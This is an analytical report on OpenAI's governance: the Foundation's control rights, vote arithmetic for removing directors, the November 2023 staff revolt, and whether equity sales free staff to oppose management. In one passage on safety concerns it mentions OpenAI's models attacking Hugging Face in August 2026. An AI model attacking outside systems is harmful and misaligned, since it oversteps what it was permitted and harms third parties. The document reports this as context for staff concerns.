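Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and the board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially reduce the stock's rights. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers will survive a stock-market listing.

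Shareholders' only power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove at most a third of the directors each year. OpenAI Group started with seven directors and had added two by September 2026, so shareholders could remove up to three of the nine in a year. The Foundation would then choose their replacements.

It is unclear whether staff shares carry a vote on removing directors. Not For Private Gain, citing Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, describes the vote as belonging to shareholders in general. In Delaware, though, shareholders can normally remove a director only if their shares also carry a vote in director elections. One clause of the certificate, reproduced in the California memorandum, implies that Class B common stock carries a vote in those elections.

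The same clause is weak evidence that staff have a different class. It requires the Foundation's approval whenever OpenAI Group issues shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B stock issued in acquisitions but none for stock issued to employees. A company that pays thousands of people in stock would find it awkward to ask each time, so it may give them shares without a vote. But the Foundation could also have approved all staff grants in advance, and neither the memorandum nor Not For Private Gain's statement identifies the class that staff own.

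### The arithmetic of a removal vote

The middle and last columns of the table assume that staff shares vote and that every share carries one vote. The middle column leaves out the pool for staff grants, because nobody can vote unissued shares. The last column also adjusts for the March 2026 round, in which OpenAI sold $122 billion of new shares, diluting existing stakes by about a seventh.

| | October 2025, including the grant pool | October 2025, issued shares only | After March 2026, issued shares only |
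|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 30.0% | 25.3% |
| Current and former staff | 26% | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| Other investors | 21% | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Part of all non-Foundation votes needed to remove a director the Foundation supports | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Part of the staff's votes needed to help the Foundation block removal | 28% | 25% | 60% |

The figures in the table are estimates. According to a joint statement quoted by Sherwood News, Microsoft's 27% already includes securities it has yet to convert into shares. Some of those securities may not carry a vote today. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion in May 2026, which would be 23.5% of the company with the grant pool included. The table's method gives 22.3% on the same basis. The difference may be because OpenAI rounded up or included the Foundation's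 right to extra shares. The August buyback and the $11 billion raised in November together change each ownership figure by less than one percentage point.

On the latest figures, Microsoft and all the other investors would together have 60.6% of the vote. To remove a director the Foundation supported, they would need another 6%, which only staff could provide. At least 40% of the staff's shares would have to vote for removal, so a united staff could protect the director. But staff might disagree, and votes are counted by share rather than by person. Brockman, a senior member of management, could alone supply well over half of the staff votes the investors needed.

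The Foundation can remove a director without a shareholder vote, so staff could not protect a director by voting. Without Microsoft's help, staff also could not remove a director whom the Foundation supported, because staff and all the other investors together would have only about half of the votes.

If staff shares carry no vote, removal becomes slightly harder. The Foundation would have 29% of the remaining votes, and the investors would need 93% of the rest to carry a removal. The Foundation would need less help to block one, and staff would lose their one chance to decide the outcome.

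The Foundation needs more than a third of the shares to block a removal alone, and it has never held that many in OpenAI Group. Each funding round issues new shares that dilute its stake, so it needs more votes from other shareholders. It keeps its right to appoint the replacements.

### Whether OpenAI needed the conversion to keep staff

OpenAI says the recapitalization gave it a structure that lets it "raise capital and attract and retain the talent" it needs. The claim about capital is easier to support. Sherwood News reported that missing a year-end deadline would have put a $20 billion SoftBank investment at risk, and OpenAI raised $122 billion within about five months of the exchange.

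The argument about talent is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. A recruit would have struggled to value a capped claim on the profits of a company that was losing money, while Anthropic paid its staff in ordinary options and RSUs. Ordinary shares are also easier to list, and a listing would let staff sell without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI grew from about 750 employees in late 2023 to roughly 4,000 in 2025 while paying them in profit participation units. The tenfold cap on the units' growth was no practical problem for a recruit who joined at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it planned to convert to ordinary shares. Some people who joined in 2025 may have accepted units because they expected to receive stock, so their hiring doesn't prove that the units would have kept attracting people without the planned conversion.

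Competition for staff continued after the conversion. Within three months OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff, which Nusca attributes to the "talent war", and The Information had reported the $50 billion stock pool for employees. The conversion probably helped with hiring, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows it was necessary.

Critics thought this was the wrong test. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity, not to build it. On that view, even a real need for more researchers would not justify a change that weakened the nonprofit.

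They also objected to the price. Before the exchange, the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps. Afterwards it had 26% of the shares but no right to those profits. Mowshowitz estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that hundreds of billions of dollars passed from the nonprofit to other owners. Transformer reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

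OpenAI replies that the board approved the terms unanimously with guidance from independent financial advisers, and that the Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

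Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how likely OpenAI was to earn profits above the caps. If that was very unlikely, 26% of the company was a good exchange for a right that would probably have paid nothing. Mowshowitz has a stronger argument if OpenAI has a realistic chance of becoming worth many trillions. Outsiders cannot calculate the answer because OpenAI has disclosed neither the final caps nor the full terms of the warrant. No court has decided the question either. Musk argued at trial that removing the caps had enriched Brockman and other executives at the charity's expense, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not consider the merits.

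The critics have a good point about control. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder with no special powers. In a letter to California's attorney general the following May, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Staff still received ordinary shares, so OpenAI could offer its researchers what it needed to without ending the nonprofit's control.

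### The effect on the cost of leaving

The exchange raised *U*, the unvested equity that employees forfeit when they leave, for those whose units had reached the cap. For example, a recruit who received a $2 million grant in 2023, when OpenAI was worth $27 billion, might still have had half of it to vest in October 2025. At a valuation of $500 billion, that half would have been worth $10 million under a strict tenfold cap and $18.5 million without one. If OpenAI never applied the cap to sales, the difference was smaller. For newer employees, *U* stayed the same at first, but it can now rise with the share price without a cap.

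The conversion probably had little effect on *S*, the value of selling rights that only current staff have, because OpenAI still decided when people could sell and had already promised former staff equal access. The new stock may have made *N*, a rival's payment, easier to agree on, because a rival that wants to replace unvested OpenAI shares no longer has to guess how an unpublished cap affects their value.

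Staff also have more to gain from growth. In the earlier example, an employee at the $20 million cap had nothing to gain from a plan with an even chance of doubling or halving OpenAI's value. With ordinary shares, the employee would end up with either $40 million or $10 million, an average of $25 million, and on expected money alone should now favour the plan.

A cautious employee might still refuse the gamble. An employee whose wealth is all in these shares would be indifferent to it if halving that wealth were exactly as bad as doubling it is good. But a board that wanted to slow the company down can no longer count on having a group of long-serving staff who gain nothing from faster growth.

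The exchange changed the Foundation's financial interests in the same direction. The nonprofit's largest potential gain used to come from profits above the caps, which staff could not share. Now the Foundation's shares rise and fall in value with the staff's, and it gains further from very fast growth through the warrant. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety and security committee towards releasing models too soon. The committee has to ignore shareholders' financial interests, but halting a release could now cost both the Foundation and the staff money.

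## November 2023: an exit threat while a share sale was pending

The clearest case of OpenAI's staff forcing a board to back down came in November 2023. They still held profit participation units, and some were weeks away from selling part of their holdings to investors led by Thrive Capital in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people who worked elsewhere: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Brockman, the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers resigned within hours, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

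Fortune (2023) reported that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made his first call that day to Joshua Kushner, the founder of Thrive. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that staff had until early December to take part in the sale and that Thrive had not yet wired any money. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that weekend, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the loss of Altman and several other top executives had put the deal in doubt. Thrive still intended to buy if it could bring Altman back, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

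On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then said he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. By Monday morning more than 500 employees had signed a letter saying they might quit and join that unit unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signatures.

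Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, so staff did not get everything they had demanded. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was immediately back on track, with investors expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock and perhaps more. The sale closed in early 2024.

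### What a mass exit would have cost

OpenAI's base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarises a Business Insider article based on unnamed staff. Suppose two employees each received a $2 million grant. The newcomer joined in spring 2023, at a valuation of $27 billion, and has no vested units yet. The veteran joined in autumn 2021, at a valuation of $20 billion, and has half their units vested and has just completed the reported two-year wait before selling. At a valuation of $86 billion, the newcomer's units are worth $6.4 million and the veteran's $8.6 million, both well below the reported tenfold cap.

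By Monday nobody could count on those values. We assume that without Altman the units would be worth half as much if staff stayed, and nothing if nearly everyone left. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, but the South China Morning Post reported that some investors were considering writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero. The table compares everyone leaving with everyone staying under Shear.

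| $ million, invented figures | Newcomer, no outside offer | Newcomer, Microsoft replaces unvested units | Veteran, no outside offer | Veteran, Microsoft replaces unvested units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested units forfeited | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Fall in value of vested units | 0 | 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| New employer's payment | 0 | −6.4 | 0 | −4.3 |
| Cost of leaving | 3.2 | −3.2 | 4.3 | 0 |

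The vested equity put at risk, *R*, and the value of sale rights, *S*, are both zero here, because cancelling worthless units would not hurt anyone and there would be no sale to miss. The dismissal had already lowered the cost of leaving by halving the value of the unvested units that a leaver would forfeit.

If Microsoft replaced unvested units at the $86 billion price, the newcomer would be $3.2 million better off leaving than staying under Shear, and the veteran would break even. Without an outside offer, both would lose millions by quitting.

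Altman's return was worth at least as much to both of them as a job at Microsoft. The newcomer's units would recover to $6.4 million, the same amount Microsoft would pay. The veteran would have $8.6 million, twice what Microsoft would pay, and might be able to sell half of it within weeks. Microsoft's offer meant that employees could afford to carry out their threat to leave, but the pending sale gave people like the veteran a reason to hope they would never have to.

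One real holding suggests that the veteran's figure is the right order of magnitude. Josh Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI since at least early 2018, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. At the 2023 valuation, the same share of the company would have been worth about $5 million, though he may have sold units or received new ones between 2023 and his testimony.

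### How far staff could rely on Microsoft

Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff, and by Saturday evening its lawyers had the paperwork ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity.

The estimate works out to about $32 million for each of 770 employees, five times the newcomer's entire holding, so it must have covered much more than ordinary employees' unvested units. It also covered Altman and his leadership team, according to The American Bazaar's account of Nadella's trial testimony. Brockman's stake alone, worth almost $30 billion in 2026, would have been worth about $3 billion at the 2023 valuation if his share of the company has not changed.

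The signatories had much weaker evidence that Microsoft would pay. They wrote in the letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, but its promise to match their pay was only verbal, according to Sohail, and one employee doubted that it would pay for lost equity. Hundreds of Microsoft employees were also reportedly furious about the promise after a year of layoffs and frozen salaries, so keeping it would have caused trouble inside the company. If the newcomer and the veteran each thought there was only an even chance that Microsoft would pay, the newcomer's cost of leaving would rise from −$3.2 million (a gain) to zero, and the veteran's from zero to $2.15 million.

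Researchers had other options. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

Some staff later admitted that they did not want to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeats a Business Insider quotation in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Others said that staff were ready to leave but would have looked for jobs at AI start-ups. Signing did not commit anyone to leaving, since the letter said only that they might quit.

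The directors had to judge the threat without knowing any of this. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made a mass exit much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, according to California Insider. Her testimony is the best evidence that an outside offer can increase employees' power over a board even if few employees want to accept it.

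Microsoft had its own reasons to make the offer, since it had invested heavily in OpenAI and depended on its models. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He told Bloomberg that Monday that Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever Altman ended up. Microsoft also influenced the settlement. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, although Nadella described their input as suggestions.

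### Whether the sale explains the signatures

The most direct evidence for a financial motive is an anonymous employee's remark to Business Insider, which DailyAI quotes. The employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive, but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". One remark shows that the motive existed, but not how common it was among more than 700 people.

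If staff signed mainly to protect their proceeds from the sale, those with nothing to sell should have been less willing to sign. Headcounts allow a rough test. OpenAI had about 400 employees when it completed its previous sale in 2023, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, so at least 370 of the 770 in November had joined since then. With the usual twelve-month cliff, none of them had any vested units. Fewer than 40 employees did not sign. Even if all of them were recent hires, about 330 of the 370 recent hires signed, or 89%.

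The cash from the sale therefore cannot have been a direct motive for nearly half the signatories. They could still have had a financial motive, because their unvested units were worth far more at an $86 billion valuation than after a collapse. The newcomer in the example had gained $4.4 million on paper in a few months. Someone who joined that autumn, perhaps at close to the sale price, had little gain to protect but could still lose much of the grant.

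A better test would compare signing rates among employees with large and small holdings, but outsiders cannot match signatures to holdings. Even complete records might not show whether holdings affected the decision to sign, because almost everyone signed. If 97% of the half of the staff with larger holdings signed and 93% of the other half did, the difference would be about 15 people, and a few employees on leave or out of contact could account for much of it.

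The same problem affects any conclusion about the employees who didn't sign. A safety researcher who supported the board, a manager who thought the letter reckless and someone who was asleep would all count as non-signatories, so their reasons for not signing would be more informative than their number.

### Critics of Altman who signed

Some of Altman's sharpest critics also signed the letter, so loyalty to him cannot explain every signature. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and signed the letter by Monday. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

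Sutskever's stake, worth $7 billion in 2026, would have been worth roughly $700 million at the price of the pending sale. He was thus among the people with the most to lose when he voted to dismiss the chief executive. His vote shows that a large holding does not always keep someone from backing a board against management. His change of mind is harder to interpret, because the collapse he feared would have destroyed both his life's work and his fortune. WIRED reported that in court he spoke only of the work, saying "I simply cared for it". Musk's lawyers tried and failed to have him treated as a hostile witness because of his stake.

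He was also the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI. He had to face the colleagues who were threatening to leave, and he changed sides before the other three. His earlier switch could reflect his equity, pressure from those colleagues, or his attachment to what they had built together.

Mira Murati, the technology chief, testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. As interim chief executive that weekend, she planned to bring him and Brockman back. She signed the letter after the directors replaced her with Shear.

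Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, told the jury that she signed the employees' letter because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. She believed that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report on SarkariForms.

Campbell's reasoning implies that Microsoft's offer made leaving easier for employees who were willing to go and gave those who dreaded the move a reason to want Altman back. A board concerned about safety might have expected support from people like Campbell, but once a mass exit looked likely, the directors could no longer offer them an independent OpenAI under new management.

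These three witnesses are not a fair sample of the staff. Musk's lawyers, who wanted to discredit Altman, chose to call Campbell, and all three spoke more than two years after the event, when they had already left the company. Their testimony shows that people could distrust Altman and still sign, but not how many did.

### Loyalty, fear and pressure from colleagues

The best evidence of loyalty is that Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft made its public offer. They had no announced job to go to, the share sale was still pending, and Brockman was risking a stake worth billions. People concerned only with money would have waited a few days to see what offers they got, even though leading AI researchers could expect good ones.

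Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. On Saturday night most of the staff publicly declared their support for the two men, according to SemiAnalysis. Employees risked little by doing so, and some may have done it because they expected Altman to win.

Some signatories held visas that depended on their jobs, so they also risked losing their right to live in the United States. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, took this as a sign of their loyalty to Altman. The risk was real but limited, because Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees and Benioff had specifically invited those on US visas to apply to Salesforce.

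Fear of collapse probably explains more signatures than loyalty does, because it could lead both Altman's admirers and his critics to sign. Staff had good reason to fear a collapse. The week before, sellers had been offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. The South China Morning Post reported that this market dried up on the day of the dismissal. The letter made a collapse more likely, since each new signature gave staff who hadn't signed more reason to expect they would be left behind in an empty company.

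Investors encouraged the fear by talking of writing their holdings down to zero, which seemed designed to press the board into resigning, according to the same report. Shontell wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter. If so, outsiders with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake were partly behind the threat, although they still needed staff to sign it.

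Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Sohail. This is plausible because by the time the last 200 people signed, more than 500 colleagues had signed, including top executives who might soon be deciding their pay and promotions. Such pressure could explain why support rose from about two-thirds of the staff to about 95%, but the first few hundred signers had no majority to follow.

These motives also reinforced one another. An employee might have admired Altman, worried about the company, owned $6 million of unvested units and had a manager who had already signed. That person could later honestly give any of the four as a reason. Public statements probably understate the financial motive because it is the least flattering to admit. The anonymous interviews, however, may have attracted people who were unusually cynical about the affair.

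### A board that did not explain itself

The signatories gave a different reason in the letter. They complained that the directors had mishandled Altman's dismissal, given too little evidence for their claim that he lacked candour, and been "negotiating in bad faith", according to a CNN report quoted by Hot Air (2023). They concluded that the directors were incapable of overseeing the company.

Others independently made the same complaint as the letter, although people who sign for money also have reason to include a respectable complaint. Murati had asked the board for a better justification, and Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done wrong. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes directors who came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees.

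The directors had more evidence than they shared, including Sutskever's memo, which staff had not seen. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, only a pattern of behaviour. A pattern is harder to explain in a short statement than a single offence, and this one would have been hard to describe without exposing the executives who had complained.

The episode is limited evidence about the effect of equity, because staff knew roughly what they could lose if Altman stayed away, but the directors gave them almost nothing to weigh against it. An employee with no equity might also have signed the letter. The result doesn't show how the same people would have acted if the directors had released the memo on Friday, or had told them that Altman was about to launch a dangerous model.

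A better-prepared board might also have secured the share sale before dismissing Altman, or at least reassured staff about it. Sutskever, who still defended the decision, testified that his fellow directors had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice.

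## Money already cashed out: does it free staff to oppose management?

By August 2026, OpenAI's current and former employees had sold about $16 billion of equity, and some could live for decades without a salary. If this money makes staff more independent, they may be more willing than they were in 2023 to back the board in a dispute with management.

That conclusion holds only if cash makes people less dependent on their employer, less dependent people act more on their convictions, and enough of OpenAI's staff care more about the board's mission than about management's plans.

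### Whether cash makes people less dependent

An employee who sells $8 million of shares in a tender offer is no richer afterward, but the money no longer depends on OpenAI's share price or on the company's permission to sell.

Suppose an employee would forfeit $2 million of unvested equity if management dismissed them. If their only other wealth is $500,000 in savings, they would lose 80% of their wealth. If they instead have $8 million in cash from past share sales, they would lose 20%. If every halving of wealth is equally painful, the loss would hurt about seven times as much in the first case.

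The best evidence on what people do after a windfall comes from *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, in which Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow about 200,000 working-age lottery players in Sweden. People who buy more tickets win more and may also differ in how they work, so the researchers compared players only within groups where luck determined the size of the prize. One such group was 1,509 people who each won exactly one fixed prize in the same draw in December 1990.

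A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, cut a winner's yearly earnings by 5.5% of average earnings, mostly because winners worked shorter hours. The share of winners in work fell by about two percentage points. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. But a large prize did not make people more likely to change employer, occupation or industry, and it reduced their income from self-employment.

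The million-kronor prize was worth about five years of the average player's earnings. In October 2025 most of OpenAI's sellers received about $8 million each, or four to five years' pay for someone with a $300,000 salary and the average stock award of $1.5 million. The two windfalls are similar by that measure, which suggests that most OpenAI sellers might stay in their jobs and work slightly less. However, the average lottery player was 49 and did not have rival companies competing to hire them. The study also measured hours and job changes, not whether winners became more willing to argue with their managers.

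Studies of companies that go public find a larger effect on departures. The economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Stronger companies are more likely to complete a listing, so to avoid a distorted comparison Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq index while companies were marketing their shares, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does going public affect innovation?* (2011). A falling market makes some companies withdraw for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Bernstein found that going public led to an exodus of skilled inventors. Dworin, who summarised the study, writes that they became roughly 18% more likely to leave and gives windfalls as one possible reason.

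*Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) applied the same method to US census records for about 800 high-tech companies. On average, 4.7% of employees left for start-ups within three years of the filing, but the researchers estimate that 17.5% did so at companies that completed their listing. Departures to established companies did not change. A plain comparison of completed and withdrawn listings showed no difference in departures to start-ups, so the finding depends entirely on the Nasdaq method.

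They also tested whether money caused the departures. If it did, departures should have risen most in industries whose share prices had done well over the previous two years, because staff there probably had more valuable stock. This was true only of men. Departures to start-ups also rose after takeovers, but only about a quarter as much, perhaps because a buyer can cancel stock options and leave staff with a smaller windfall.

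A later version of the study, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020), counted only people who took key positions at start-ups. A completed listing raised the rate of such moves by more than five percentage points, with stronger effects among younger and better-paid employees. The researchers now attributed the departures to the change in ownership, arguing that listed companies experiment less, so people who like risky projects leave. Unhappiness could also play a part. *The Hidden Cost of Going Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), based on 3.7 million reviews on the job site Glassdoor, reports that employees become significantly less satisfied after a listing.

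OpenAI could help separate these explanations, because its staff have received cash without the company going public. If money drives people out, departures should have risen after the share sales of October 2025 and August 2026. If the change to public ownership drives them out, the rise should come after OpenAI goes public. The company has not published the turnover figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

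### Whether independent people act on their convictions

OpenAI's current and former staff have voiced concerns publicly or through the press many times since June 2024. The table covers six of the main cases.

| Protest | Number of people | Current or former | Named or anonymous | Backed a board against management? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on the right to warn, June 2024 | 11 from OpenAI, 2 from Google DeepMind | at OpenAI, 4 current and 7 former | 5 former OpenAI staff named, 6 signers anonymous | No |
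| Court filing on the restructuring, April 2025 | 12 | all former | all named | Defended the nonprofit's control, but opposed the board's own plan |
| Letter to the attorneys general, April 2025 | 10 from OpenAI, plus outside experts and groups | all former | all named | Defended the nonprofit's control, but opposed the board's own plan |
| Letter on military use of AI, February 2026 | more than 50 from OpenAI, almost 400 from Google | all current | about half named | No |
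| Statement on the pace of AI, July 2026 | 1,134 at first, across several companies | current | listed by name | No |
| Interviews about unreleased models, November 2026 | more than two dozen, on OpenAI and Anthropic | staff and outsiders | anonymous | None reported |

Everyone from OpenAI who put their name to the first three protests had already left the company. In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to use critics' vested equity to retaliate against them. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. So did two former employees, although OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier not to cancel anyone's vested units.

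This supports the idea that depending on an employer keeps people quiet, since former staff have no salary, promotion or unvested equity to lose. But cash does not seem to have made the open critics willing to speak. Kokotajlo had most of his family's wealth in OpenAI units when he resigned. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees behind the court filing, had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and could have lost money if Musk's lawsuit had succeeded.

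Kokotajlo and Markov may be unusually committed, and cash might embolden people whose convictions are weaker. If so, current staff should have become more outspoken after the large sale of October 2025, and there is some sign that they did. In February 2026, Engadget reported that current employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set during a dispute with the US defence secretary. About half of all the signers gave their names, whereas none of OpenAI's current staff had done so in 2024. However, the OpenAI signers were probably between 1% and 2% of its workforce, and asking their leaders to uphold limits is less confrontational than accusing them of recklessness.

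The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), attracted far more people. It had 1,134 signers on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September (Fortune, 2026). But it is a poor test of independence from management, because senior managers signed it too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

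By November, some of the criticism was again aimed at executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

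These interviews appeared three months after OpenAI's $7 billion share sale, so the timing fits the idea that cash frees people to speak. It fits at least as well with the idea that the year's safety incidents prompted them to speak. In early August, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already quoted a source describing "a lot of real concern" among researchers. The November sources did not want to be named, whatever their finances, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had sold shares.

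### Whose side those convictions favour

Some people did join OpenAI because of the nonprofit. In the 2025 court filing, the twelve former employees wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who cared about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from rivals, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

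It is unknown how many colleagues agreed with them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, concludes from the revolt of November 2023 that a vast majority of staff preferred to work at a more traditional start-up, partly because it would make their equity worth millions. The revolt is weak evidence for that, since some of Altman's critics also signed the staff letter.

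People can also believe in the mission without trusting the board. The signers of the June 2024 letter wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome AI companies' financial incentives. When former staff defended the nonprofit's control in April 2025, the nonprofit's directors were planning to give up that control. The signers of the Not For Private Gain letter asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had the independence, information and will "to push back against management". They also wanted the removal of any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's restructuring decision. Fortune reported that they sent a copy of the letter to the board.

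Since 2023, the board and management have had no open dispute in which employees could side with the board. Platformer noted that the new directors supported Altman in the months after his return. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the safety and security committee delayed models. The fact that staff have not backed the board against management is therefore weak evidence of how they would act in such a dispute.

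Safety-minded staff may not see management as the opponent, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills quotes Altman calling the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. An employee who wants AI development to slow down might turn to Pachocki for help before turning to a part-time director they have never met.

### Dissenters who leave before the board needs them

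Employees with enough money to defy management can also afford to resign. The employee with $8 million in cash can afford to forfeit $2 million by being dismissed, but could also forfeit it by quitting and avoid a fight. Someone who thinks OpenAI is being reckless may see little reason to stay unless they expect to change it from inside. By the time the board needs allies, the employees most likely to help may have left.

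The signatures on the April 2025 letter fit this worry. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it and listed the years they had worked there. At least six were employees in November 2023, and all six had left by the end of 2024. Seven of the ten had joined by 2020, early enough to have received units that later rose many times in value, though none of them said in the letter how much they sold.

Other safety staff have left too. Platformer reported that Sutskever resigned in May 2024, followed by Jan Leike and a handful of colleagues. Leike led the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. In February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which it had created to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The head of safety systems announced his departure days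 before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. Josh Achiam, whose stake was worth more than $50 million, had announced his departure by late July, when Mowshowitz discussed his farewell message in *AI #179 Part 2*.

It is hard to say how much any of these departures had to do with money. Kokotajlo expected to lose money by leaving. Leike now works at Anthropic, so he did not leave to live off his savings. The Swedish lottery winners mostly stayed in their jobs, which suggests that a windfall alone seldom makes people change employer. Cash probably matters most to people who already want to leave but are delaying because of what they would forfeit.

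Hiring may have weakened any group of dissenters more than departures did. In an invented example, 200 of OpenAI's 700 employees would back the board in a dispute. A quarter of these board supporters leave each year, compared with a tenth of everyone else, and the company grows to 4,000 people over three years.

| | Board supporters left after three years | Share of the original group still there | Share of all 4,000 staff |
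|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters leave at the same rate as others | 146 | 29% | 3.6% |
| Supporters leave faster | 84 | 19% | 2.1% |

The faster departures removed 62 of the board's supporters. But even without this loss, supporters would fall from 29% of the staff to less than 4%, unless some new recruits shared their views. OpenAI's real workforce also grew so much that, even if everyone who worked there in November 2023 had stayed, they would have made up less than a fifth of it in 2025.

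New recruits may care just as much about safety, but most of their equity is unvested and they have little or no cash from share sales, so they are less able to act on that concern. The employees best placed financially to defy management are therefore often long-serving ones, who can also leave most easily.

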